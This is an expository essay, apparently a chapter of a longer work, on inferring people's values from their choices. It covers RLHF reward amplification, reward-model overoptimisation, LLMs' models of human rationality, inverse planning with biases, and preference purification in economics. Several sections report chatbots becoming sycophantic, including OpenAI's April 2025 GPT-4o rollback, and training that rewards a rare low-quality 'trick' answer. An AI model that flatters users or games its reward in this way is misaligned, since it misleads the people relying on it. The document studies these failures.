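### Beyond the answers people rated

A small error in the reward can do little harm while the chatbot gives the kinds of answer that people rated. Training changes the mix of answers. In the standard theory, the trained chatbot's probability of giving an answer is

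new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

where k measures how hard the developers push for reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original chatbot agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. If the reward model scores agreement 1 unit higher, the trained chatbot agrees 40% of the time at k = 1 and 83% of the time at k = 3. Raters may have had only a mild liking for agreement, but training multiplies it.

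In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief. They prove that training increases it exactly when answers that agree with the user earn more reward than answers that correct the user, after weighting each answer by the exponential of its reward. With light training, comparing average rewards is enough.

Even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, the average reward can favour correction. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is outrageous. In log-odds, the scale the reward model uses for preference, the nine mild preferences for agreement add up to about 3.6, while the one strong preference against it is about 4.6, so the average reward slightly favours correction. But including both sides of a political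 dispute in the data doesn't remove the bias towards agreement, because raters can favour whichever answer agrees with the user.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by writing false beliefs into factual questions and generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot agree more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and correct the user more often on the rest. So optimisation can make a chatbot more or less truthful, depending on what the reward model learned about that kind of question from raters' choices.

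Training can also favour answers that raters hardly ever saw. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Original probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Among the answers people would normally compare, the reward correctly ranks the good one above the mediocre one. The reward keeps rising as k increases. By the formula above, average quality also rises at first, from 0.74 to 0.86 at k = 30, as the chatbot drops the mediocre answer. At k = 300, quality has fallen to 0.43 because the chatbot now gives the rare trick 94% of the time.

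*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers found the same rise and fall. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, so they could measure the true reward as a chatbot moved away from its original behaviour. But the fall isn't inevitable, because some errors in a reward model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The harm comes from errors that are larger for the answers training favours.

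Correcting one known shortcut can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely reason is that leaving out doubts and qualifications shortens an answer, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

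Developers often test such a correction on a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can't distinguish a real improvement from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true value of every answer in the set. The same corrected reward can improve one chatbot and harm another, depending on which answers each tends to give, and testing on the fixed set doesn't show which will happen. The tenant's observer has the same difficulty, because no test on flats from the old market shows what the system will do when the missing pair appears. Developers can at least generate answers from the newly trained chatbot and check them, including for faults they weren't trying to fix. But none of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed was published with enough of this evidence.

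### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI ran into the problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

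OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a GPT‑4o update became sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer, click thumbs-up, and later regret the decision it encouraged.

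Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people used the model, so it could easily have had the same flaw as the new reward. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It released the update because of the trial users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

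This is the clearest public case of a widely used system getting worse after its developers gave more weight to people's immediate choices. It doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements that would separate their effects. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

### How language models interpret choices

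A language model also has to interpret people's choices when it advises someone or acts for them. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the models' predictions about people were accurate.

The researchers used choices13k, a data set of about 13,000 choice problems between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem, each of them five times. The researchers kept the 9,831 problems in which people could see the odds and got feedback, and asked five language models to predict what a person would choose. They compared these predictions with people's actual choices and with the choices of someone who always takes the gamble with the highest expected value (its average payoff).

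In a separate test, the models had to infer preferences from choices. Alan Jern and colleagues had earlier shown people 47 choices between groups of sweets and asked them to rank how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Liu and colleagues gave the models the same choices in pairs and built a ranking from their answers. These are the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

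| Model | Predictions and people's real choices | Predictions and highest expected value | Inferences and people's inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the options that had the highest expected value. GPT-4o therefore predicted the choices of people who almost always calculate correctly, and such people are rare. When asked instead to predict what monkeys would choose, it gave answers that were less rational and closer to what the humans had done.

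When GPT-4-Turbo answered without step-by-step reasoning, it no longer overestimated people's rationality, but it still didn't model them well. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with real choices and 0.41 with expected value. The best explanation the researchers found was that it sometimes ignored the odds.

Much stronger models have since replaced all five. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that newer reasoning models still maximise expected gains by default when they choose for themselves. This matches Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value. But a model can choose rationally and still predict that people won't, so the newer result doesn't show whether current models overestimate how rational people are. Language models can learn to avoid this error. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model trained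 on choices13k itself predicted people's choices about as well as the best specialised models.

GPT-4o's inferences about other people's preferences almost match those that people make (last column of the table). This is not entirely reassuring, because people also interpret each other as more rational than they are. In Jern's experiment, participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of an ideal observer who assumes that choosers add up the value of everything in each group and usually take the group with the higher total.

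In one of the 47 choices, someone takes one sweet and leaves two others. This has the same form as the tenant's missing pair, in which the tenant takes a flat that is only near work over one that is quiet and bright. People and language models both tend to treat such a choice as strong evidence that the chooser likes the one thing a great deal, which is the wrong conclusion about the tenant. The correlation of 0.97 can't reveal this error because it measures agreement with human observers, who didn't know how much the chooser liked each sweet.

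## Can the heuristics be learned together with the values?

Most of the observers so far chose a planner in advance and inferred only the values. An observer can instead treat both as unknown and look for the planner-value pair that best explains the choices. Because any values can fit any behaviour when paired with the right planner, this works only if the researchers add an assumption, such as a short list of possible biases. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) makes such assumptions explicit by separating what the analyst imposes on a model from what the analyst learns from data.

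The smallest step away from a fixed planner is to let β vary. Horter and colleagues propose lowering it where a cognitive bias is likely to distort a rater's judgement. Suppose an observer is deciding whether a rater values the first of two answers 1 unit more or 1 unit less than the second. Each time the rater picks the first answer, the odds that the rater values it more go up by a factor of 2.7 if β is 1, but only 1.2 if β is 0.2. Lowering β slows the observer's mistake but doesn't correct it, because a consistent bias pushes the same way every time, and ten choices at the lower β still multiply the odds by 7.4. The observer also has to know in advance where people are likely to be biased.

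### Writing the biases down

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes specific biases mathematically and infers them jointly with preferences. People in its model can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They can also discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

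In one of their examples, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Suppose k is 1, the donut shop is worth 6 to her and the café is worth 10. At the start, the shop is five steps away and the café seven, so the shop counts for 6/6 = 1 and the café for 10/8 = 1.25. She heads for the café. One step from the shop, the shop counts for 6/2 = 3 and the café for 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in. Alice is "naive" because she doesn't foresee this change of mind. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

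An observer who knows that Alice is naive and that the shop is worth 6 to her can infer that the café is worth between 8 and 12. If it were worth less than 8, she wouldn't have set out for it, and if it were worth more than 12, she would have walked past the shop. An observer who allows only for random mistakes has to treat her detour as a random mistake.

Evans and colleagues also tested a case in which someone eats at a donut shop twice and once takes the long way round and eats at the café. Their program gave a 59% probability that this person prefers the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Among 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (±7 percentage points) said the person preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split.

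People seem to think of such explanations unprompted. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a single trip in their own words, they mentioned temptation, false beliefs about which places were open, and a preference for one donut shop over another. Temptation was less common than the other two. The program also rated it lower, because temptation explains the route only if the values fall within a narrow range, as they do for Alice.

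The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the true planner is on the researchers' list and that every value within a set range is equally likely at first. The comparison with human judges shows that the program's inferences roughly match people's. This is a limited success, since people would probably misread the tenant too. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need other standards.

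A wrong list of biases can lead a system to act against a person's values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and a system acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

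### Inferring what the person has overlooked

People also simplify the world before they plan. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that people can reach only by walking through unlocked buildings. If this person thinks the buildings are locked, they will go to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes they know the buildings are unlocked will wrongly infer that they prefer fast food.

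Rane and colleagues tested this with mazes that had a pink goal, a yellow goal, and solid-looking blocks with passages through them. A simulated walker who preferred the pink goal but didn't notice the passages could reach it in only one of three mazes, and went to the yellow goal in the other two. A program that inferred only the walker's values concluded with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. A program that also inferred whether the walker understood the passages got the preference right. Of 100 human participants, 70% also got it right, and at least 98% were right in each of three easier cases.

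Watching someone in several environments helped here, unlike in the tenant's case. One maze revealed the walker's preference, and the second program already included "doesn't notice the passages" as a possible explanation for the walker's behavior in the other two. The researchers had coded that explanation by hand, and they acknowledge that real situations contain countless other features a person might overlook.

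The instructions also told the human participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the passages, and that each walker would always pick their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The second statement is a normative assumption, and it rules out a walker who likes pink but chooses yellow out of habit. The experiment therefore shows that people can use such an assumption well when given one.

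### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list of biases by using a neural network as the planner. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and gives the probability of each move. The researchers could adjust the network until its moves matched a person's, or keep it fixed and adjust the rewards.

They tried two methods, both of which assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. The first also assumes that the researchers know the person's rewards in some tasks. They trained a model of the person's planning on 7,000 such tasks, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method needs no known rewards but assumes that the person plans almost optimally. It starts with a network trained to copy a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Without that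 start, the method couldn't distinguish someone who maximises the true rewards from someone who minimises the reversed ones, because both would behave the same way.

Shah and colleagues tested the methods on grids with 12 kinds of simulated people. One kind was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were the same types with random mistakes added. The researchers calculated how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards. They also changed the walls and checked how well each method predicted the simulated people's moves in the new grids.

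| Method | Share of possible reward earned, on average | Moves predicted correctly in the new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 67% | 54–62% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 80% | 54–63% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 90% | 55–63% |
| Network that starts near optimal and learns both | 86% | 56–64% |
| Network that learns both from scratch | 3% | 62–73% |
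| Exact calculation that assumes a nearly optimal person | 72% | 20–26% |

Among the methods that used a network, learning the planner clearly did better than assuming one. But the network planned imperfectly, which lowered the reward. For people who made no random errors, the exact calculation earned 88–99% of the possible reward, even when those people had biases it didn't model. The network trained on known rewards earned 81–92%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network is much larger than the gain from learning people's biases.

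That seems too pessimistic for people who do slip. For two of the six noisy kinds, the exact calculation earned only 9%, while the network trained on known rewards earned at least 79% for all six. The grids may also have been too easy. Shah and colleagues suspect a system could do nearly as well as possible just by finding the best square and staying there. Choosing a flat for the tenant requires more, because the system has to know how much quiet and brightness would make up for a longer commute.

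The network that learned both the heuristics and the values from scratch predicted people's moves best but inferred their values worst. It earned the same 2.6% for all 12 kinds of people, which suggests that it learned to predict moves almost without using the rewards. That would make it close to the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The exact calculation predicted moves worst but inferred values fairly well. So a developer who tested these methods by their predictions in a changed environment would have picked the network, whose inferred values were nearly worthless. The prediction scores are hard to compare with a perfect score, because several moves are often equally good.

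Rewards are sometimes known outside simulations. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson, Rust and others, which assumed that servers care only about winning the game. This assumption let the researchers infer servers' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' mistakes.

An observer could try something similar with the tenant, using a game that awards 3 points for a near flat, 2 for a quiet one and 2 for a bright one. If the tenant chooses a flat that is only near, for 3 points, when a quiet and bright one would earn 4, the observer has good evidence of a shortcut. But the tenant may add up the points carefully when they are on the screen and still use the shortcut when choosing a home. Shah and colleagues point out that people may well have different biases in different tasks,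 because they use rules specific to each task.

Even if the game reveals the right planner, it doesn't reveal the tenant's values, because choices made by a lexicographic rule don't show how much each attribute matters. Knowing this is better than being confident that the weights are 4, 2 and 1, but it doesn't settle which flat a system should choose.

### Inferring what people pay attention to

Some recent work reverses the usual problem by assuming that the researchers know a person's values and inferring only the planner. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, do this for attention. They build on "value-guided construal", a theory from Mark Ho and colleagues of how people simplify a situation before planning. A construal is a mental picture that includes some objects and leaves out others. Its value is

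reward earned by planning with that picture − number of objects in it

A driver overtaking on a motorway, for example, should notice the car in front and the car in the passing lane. Noticing a third car, parked at the roadside, takes effort and doesn't improve the plan.

Banerjee and colleagues add biases that people learn from experience. Someone who has driven for years in North Dakota may look for ice by default, while someone from southern California may tend to ignore it. In the model, the probability of a construal is proportional to exp(value + bias), and the bias adds a number λ for each object of a certain type. The driver is more likely to notice such objects if λ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

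The researchers tested whether an observer could work out these biases from driving alone. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and gave each driver a random λ between −50 and 50 for each type of object. Hitting a cone cost 10 points and hitting a parked car cost 100, while ice could make the car slip sideways into something else. From 125 trips per driver, the method recovered the biases about ice and cones well but was much less accurate about parked cars.

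A simplified case shows why the more consequential bias was harder to recover. Suppose a driver is certain to hit anything they fail to notice, and can avoid anything they do notice at no cost. Then

P(notice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(cost of hitting it − 1 + λ)))

For a parked car, the number after the minus sign is between 49 and 149, so the driver virtually always notices the car whatever λ is. For a cone, the number is between −41 and 59. The driver almost always misses the cone if λ is well below −9 and almost always notices it if λ is well above −9, so the driver's behaviour is evidence about the bias.

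A bias that doesn't affect behaviour in the environment where the observer watches may still matter in another. When the penalty for hitting a parked car is 100 points, an observer can't tell a driver with a λ of −50 from one with a λ of 50. If the penalty were only 30 points, the first driver would almost never notice a parked car, and the second always would.

Banerjee and colleagues also looked for a case in which ordinary IRL, which assumes that drivers notice everything, couldn't explain an inattentive driver. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice. The IRL method was given the true rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice and a further bonus for ice between two cones. It could also adjust the discount rate and the amount of random error. The best fit was still poor. The inattentive driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted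 driver mostly crossed the first, moved more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal.

This failure depends on limiting the rewards to a few plausible ones. Cao and colleagues' formula shows that IRL, with enough freedom in choosing rewards, can match how often any driver makes each move in each place. But those rewards could be useless on another road. An observer who considers only plausible rewards at least gets a warning when none of them fit. The observer gets no such warning from the tenant's choices, because values of 4, 2 and 1 are plausible and fit them perfectly.

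For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings from real roads. Each driver had different biases about which vehicles to notice, such as those heading in a different direction. The method recovered the biases reliably from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. The surrounding traffic followed recorded human paths, but a trained program drove the car whose biases the method inferred. The simulated drivers formed one picture of the scene at the start of each trip and never updated it. The researchers also knew which three biases to look for. The test shows that the calculation works in complex traffic, but not whether human drivers fit the model.

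*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates people who act sensibly on faulty memories, like someone looking for a phone where they only think they left it. Its method needed fewer than 100 steps in a maze to estimate how quickly a simulated person forgets. An assistant could use this estimate to decide whether to give someone a gentle reminder or direct advice. But the method works only if the maze and the form that forgetting takes are already known.

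Neither experiment infers the planner and the values together. Banerjee and colleagues suggest doing so as a next step. This would bring back the ambiguity that knowing the rewards removed. For example, a driver who crosses ice may not have noticed it or may not mind the risk.

### Clues from how people decide

An observer might learn more about the planner by recording what people look at and how long they take. Psychologists often study planning with a task called Mouselab-MDP, in which a branching tree hides a reward at each point. People pay to reveal rewards one click at a time, then choose a path. Their clicks show which rewards they checked before choosing.

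*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) used simulated planners to study which trees reveal most about how far ahead someone plans and how much they remember. For example, a tree with only two levels can't distinguish someone who plans two steps ahead from someone who plans three. No single tree was best by every measure used. Villin and colleagues chose environments to reveal a person's values, but an observer who doesn't know how the person plans may need different environments to find out.

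In principle, response times could help with the tenant, because the two planner-value pairs predict the same choice but different delays. When the choice is between a flat that is only near and one that is quiet and bright, the tenant's rule needs only one comparison, so the tenant should decide quickly. Someone who adds up values of 4, 2 and 1 would have to compare totals of 4 and 3, and would probably take longer because the totals are close. Banerjee and colleagues note that researchers who study drivers' attention already use gaze and reaction times.

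However, a quick choice can also come from a strong preference. Someone who values nearness at 100 has no reason to hesitate, or even to check whether the other flat is quiet. Gaze data could show that the tenant never looked at the noise rating, but not whether the tenant would care about noise after moving in. Kämmer and colleagues' drilling experiment also showed that people's searches don't always reveal their rule.

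Clicks, glances and pauses are behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. Such data help mainly when an observer has already narrowed the planners to a few plausible ones that predict different clicks or delays.

### Do jointly learned models work somewhere new?

There is very little evidence on this for real people. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people, let alone on testing the results in a new environment. Shah and colleagues came close to such a test by changing the walls in their grids, but they used simulated people.

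Some work has used real choices. Rawat and Rust describe a method by William Hoiles and colleagues, who applied it to comments on YouTube. The method infers both people's rewards and how much effort attention takes them. It can show that people's choices are consistent with limited attention, but not that the inferred rewards would guide a system well on another site.

The better-tested models assume rational choice. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group would behave under changed conditions. This is good evidence that such models can predict choices in a new environment. As with the BART forecast, though, a correct prediction doesn't show that the inferred values are right.

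Experiments like Bröder and Schiffer's share market could provide a more direct test, because the researchers know that participants want to earn money. An observer who didn't know how much each outcome paid could use people's choices in the first market to infer both the value of each outcome and the rule they were using. A system could then use those values to choose for them in the second market, where a different rule is profitable. The money it earned would show whether the method had learned what people wanted or only copied their rule.

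## Is there a settled value behind a heuristic choice?

Money measured the value of choices in Bröder and Schiffer's share market, but there is no comparable measure for flats. The tenant's values of 3 for nearness, 2 for quiet and 2 for brightness are assumptions of the example, and a real tenant may have no such numbers in mind. A system acting in the new city would then have no original value to recover, and it would no longer be obvious what a correct answer is.

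### Stripping out the mistakes

Economists who study irrational choices often assume that a real preference lies behind them. They treat some choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes, and take the result as what the person really wants. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification".

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives an easy case. American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, and many are hurt or killed by traffic coming from the right. Looking left first is a sensible habit at home. The visitors plainly want to cross safely, and a machine helping them should serve that wish rather than infer from the accidents that they don't mind being hit.

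Inferring true preferences from choices can easily become circular. Bernheim (2016) points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that economists often identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and identify true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by defining welfare in terms of choice, without assuming any true preferences behind the choices.

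They describe each choice by the options and by an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation, such as the order of the options or the time of day, that may affect what a person picks but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on their behalf. One option is "unambiguously chosen" over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. This ranking can't be circular, because if a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, a person offered all three could never pick any of them.

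Bernheim and Rangel do not resolve conflicts between a person's choices. Someone who splits their savings evenly across the funds offered puts 80% in stocks with one list of funds and 20% with another. If we treat the list as an ancillary condition, neither mix is unambiguously chosen over the other, so a system could justify either. Bernheim gives the example of a person who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put. He concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other standard that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer pairs of options than theirs.

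Defining welfare by choice also removes much of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved. The tenant might add up values of 4, 2 and 1, or go attribute by attribute with values of 3, 2 and 2. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so under this definition they imply the same conclusions about what is good for the tenant. If the tenant would always take the near-only flat over the quiet and bright one, the near-only flat is better, and a system that picks it makes no error. The shortcut counts as a mistake only if there is a reason to discard the choices it produces.

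### Which choices to discard

Bernheim and Rangel discard a choice if the person was wrong about what the options were, for example because they overlooked something, forgot it, or misjudged what would follow. They allow evidence other than choices to identify such cases. Suppose someone picks one option when they hear the descriptions and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide. A brain scan or a simple test of what the person knew could also provide this kind of evidence.

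Bernheim and Rangel's test could therefore treat two tenants with identical records differently. The first stops reading as soon as she sees that one flat is nearer, and never learns that the other is quiet. The second reads both descriptions in full and still takes the nearer flat. The test would discard the first tenant's choice and keep the second's. Gaze data could help to distinguish the two tenants.

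Bernheim defends keeping the second tenant's choice by distinguishing direct judgments, which concern things people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, which concern how to get those things. In his example, Norma likes apples more than pears but picks the box of pears because she wrongly remembers that it holds bananas. Her indirect judgment about which box to pick is mistaken, though her direct judgment about fruit is sound. Bernheim says that economic research has found many errors in indirect judgments and none in direct ones. On this view, someone who thinks the second tenant cares too much about nearness is only disagreeing with the tenant about how to live.

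Discarding suspect choices can leave very little evidence of what a person values. If the first tenant always stops reading early, most of the informative choices are suspect. For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people who decide well. A system that did this for the tenant would have to assume that careful tenants care about quiet as much as this one does.

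Asking people which of their choices should count doesn't settle the matter either. Someone might pick fruit when ordering a week ahead but cake when ordering at the counter. If they say a week ahead that the fruit choice should count, they are again choosing while the cake is a week away. Favoring the choice they make most often is no better, because they may have understood the options properly only on the occasion when they chose differently.

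*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that choices can't show which conditions are ancillary, so the analyst must bring in an outside view of what matters, which is another normative assumption. Bernheim and Rangel largely concede this. They say that analysts may classify conditions differently, and that their method at least shows where a disagreement comes from.

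### A rational agent inside the person

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that some choices are plain mistakes. Households often fail to choose the cheapest of several suppliers selling identical energy, and it's safe to assume they would rather pay less. It is harder to judge whether a choice is a mistake when nothing outside the person ranks the options, as price does here.

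In a 1990 experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and named the sums for which they would sell it. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the choosers' figure was too low or the sellers' too high.

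Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but this may not determine which matters more. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front, as Joe does.

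If we insist that a rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, and it would be hard to argue that Joe had held that ranking all along.

Hausman replied that correcting a person's preferences requires no inner agent. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets eating sweets, we can say that he prefers fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer by adding that Joe also thinks small pleasures matter and that a person can be too strict. At the counter, he decides that, on balance, he favours cake, and in front of the mirror he regrets it. But if he had been short of money and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that too. Asking Joe which version of him is the true one doesn't help if his answer depends on where he is when asked. Sugden makes a similar point in an exchange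 with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, arguing that a judgment that changes with the context can't determine the context in which someone should choose.

Some philosophers define Joe's corrected preferences without appealing to an inner agent. On their view, these are the preferences of a person as much like Joe as possible whose beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together. This is a better answer than Hausman's, but there may be two such people equally like Joe, one who eats the cake and one who doesn't.

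Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, states the difficulty as a dilemma. If purified preferences are preferences people already have, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own judgment, which is hard to believe. If they are what people would want under better conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, someone who knew everything would not want to read, but that is no reason to take books away from someone who knows little. Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's method, as Bernheim later interpreted it, withstands the criticism. That seems right, because the method can leave Joe's cake and fruit unranked.

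Infante and colleagues accept that a professional may adjust a client's inconsistent choices to fit a model, as long as nobody claims to have discovered the client's real wishes. They compare this to making a map of unemployment, which requires assigning one address to a person with two homes. Weights of 3, 2 and 2 for a real tenant might be a convention of this kind. A system would then have no original value to apply in the new city, only more or less reasonable ways of filling a gap. Sugden prefers to judge a change by whether it gives people more options. By that standard, a system that adds quiet, bright flats to the tenant's list has helped, whichever flat the tenant takes. But Thoma notes that this standard can't compare two lists unless one contains everything on the other.

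### Preferences made when someone asks

Psychologists such as Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein think that people often construct a preference when they need one. Some of the evidence comes from preference reversals. Many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but name a higher price for the unlikely one. Infante and colleagues point out that neither asking for a choice nor asking for a price is obviously biased, so neither is a better guide to the true preference.

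Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec ran the best-known experiment on arbitrary values in 2003. They asked people whether they would buy various goods for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher digits offered more. Yet they ranked similar goods sensibly, for example offering more for the better of two wines. The researchers called this combination "coherent arbitrariness". But Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in work published in 2012 and found that the digits had only a very weak effect on offers for ordinary goods and none on offers for lotteries.

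Bernheim and Rangel show what follows if the pattern is real. In their model, a person's choices maximise

u(y) + d × v(z)

where y and z are amounts of two goods and d depends on the anchor, such as the digits. For any fixed d, the person is perfectly consistent. Across all the values of d, only some comparisons come out the same way every time.

The tenant's values may be unsettled in a way that affects only one comparison between flats. Suppose quiet and brightness are always worth 2 each, but nearness is worth anything from 3 to 5, depending on whether the tenant has just sat through a long commute. Of the 28 pairs of flats, 27 compare the same way at every value in that range, including the two ties. The exception is the pair in which one flat is only near and the other is quiet and bright but not near. The quiet and bright flat is better by 1 when nearness is worth 3, and worse by 1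 when nearness is worth 5. The old market never offered this pair, so the tenant never had to settle how the two flats compared. The learners in Bavard and Palminteri's experiments had likewise never settled how symbols from different pairs compared.

If the tenant's values are like this, the regret of 1 unit per choice in the new city is not a fact about the tenant. The old choices were good evidence about 27 pairs, and there was nothing to learn about the last one. Bernheim now thinks people probably work this way, combining the many things they care about only when a choice or a question requires it.

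One response is to aim for what the tenant would choose after careful reflection in the new city. But the result of reflection can depend on where it starts. Infante and colleagues discuss the statistician Leonard Savage, who considered two choices in the 1950s:

| | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
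| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Savage preferred the first gamble in choice 1 and the second in choice 2, which broke the rules of Savage's own theory of rational choice. To resolve the conflict, Savage imagined the gambles as 100 lottery tickets. In each choice, 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble one takes, so only the other 11 matter. The question in both choices is then whether to give up a sure $500,000 for 10 chances in 11 of winning $2,500,000. Savage preferred to keep the $500,000, and so switched to the first gamble in choice 2. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Savage could instead have trusted the original answer to choice 2 and changed the answer to choice 1.

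Another response is to wait until the tenant has lived in the flat. Experience can correct a wrong guess about what noise is like, but it may not settle how much nearness matters, because the same tenant might come to regret the noise in the near flat or the commute from the quiet one.

### Rules that people refuse to reopen

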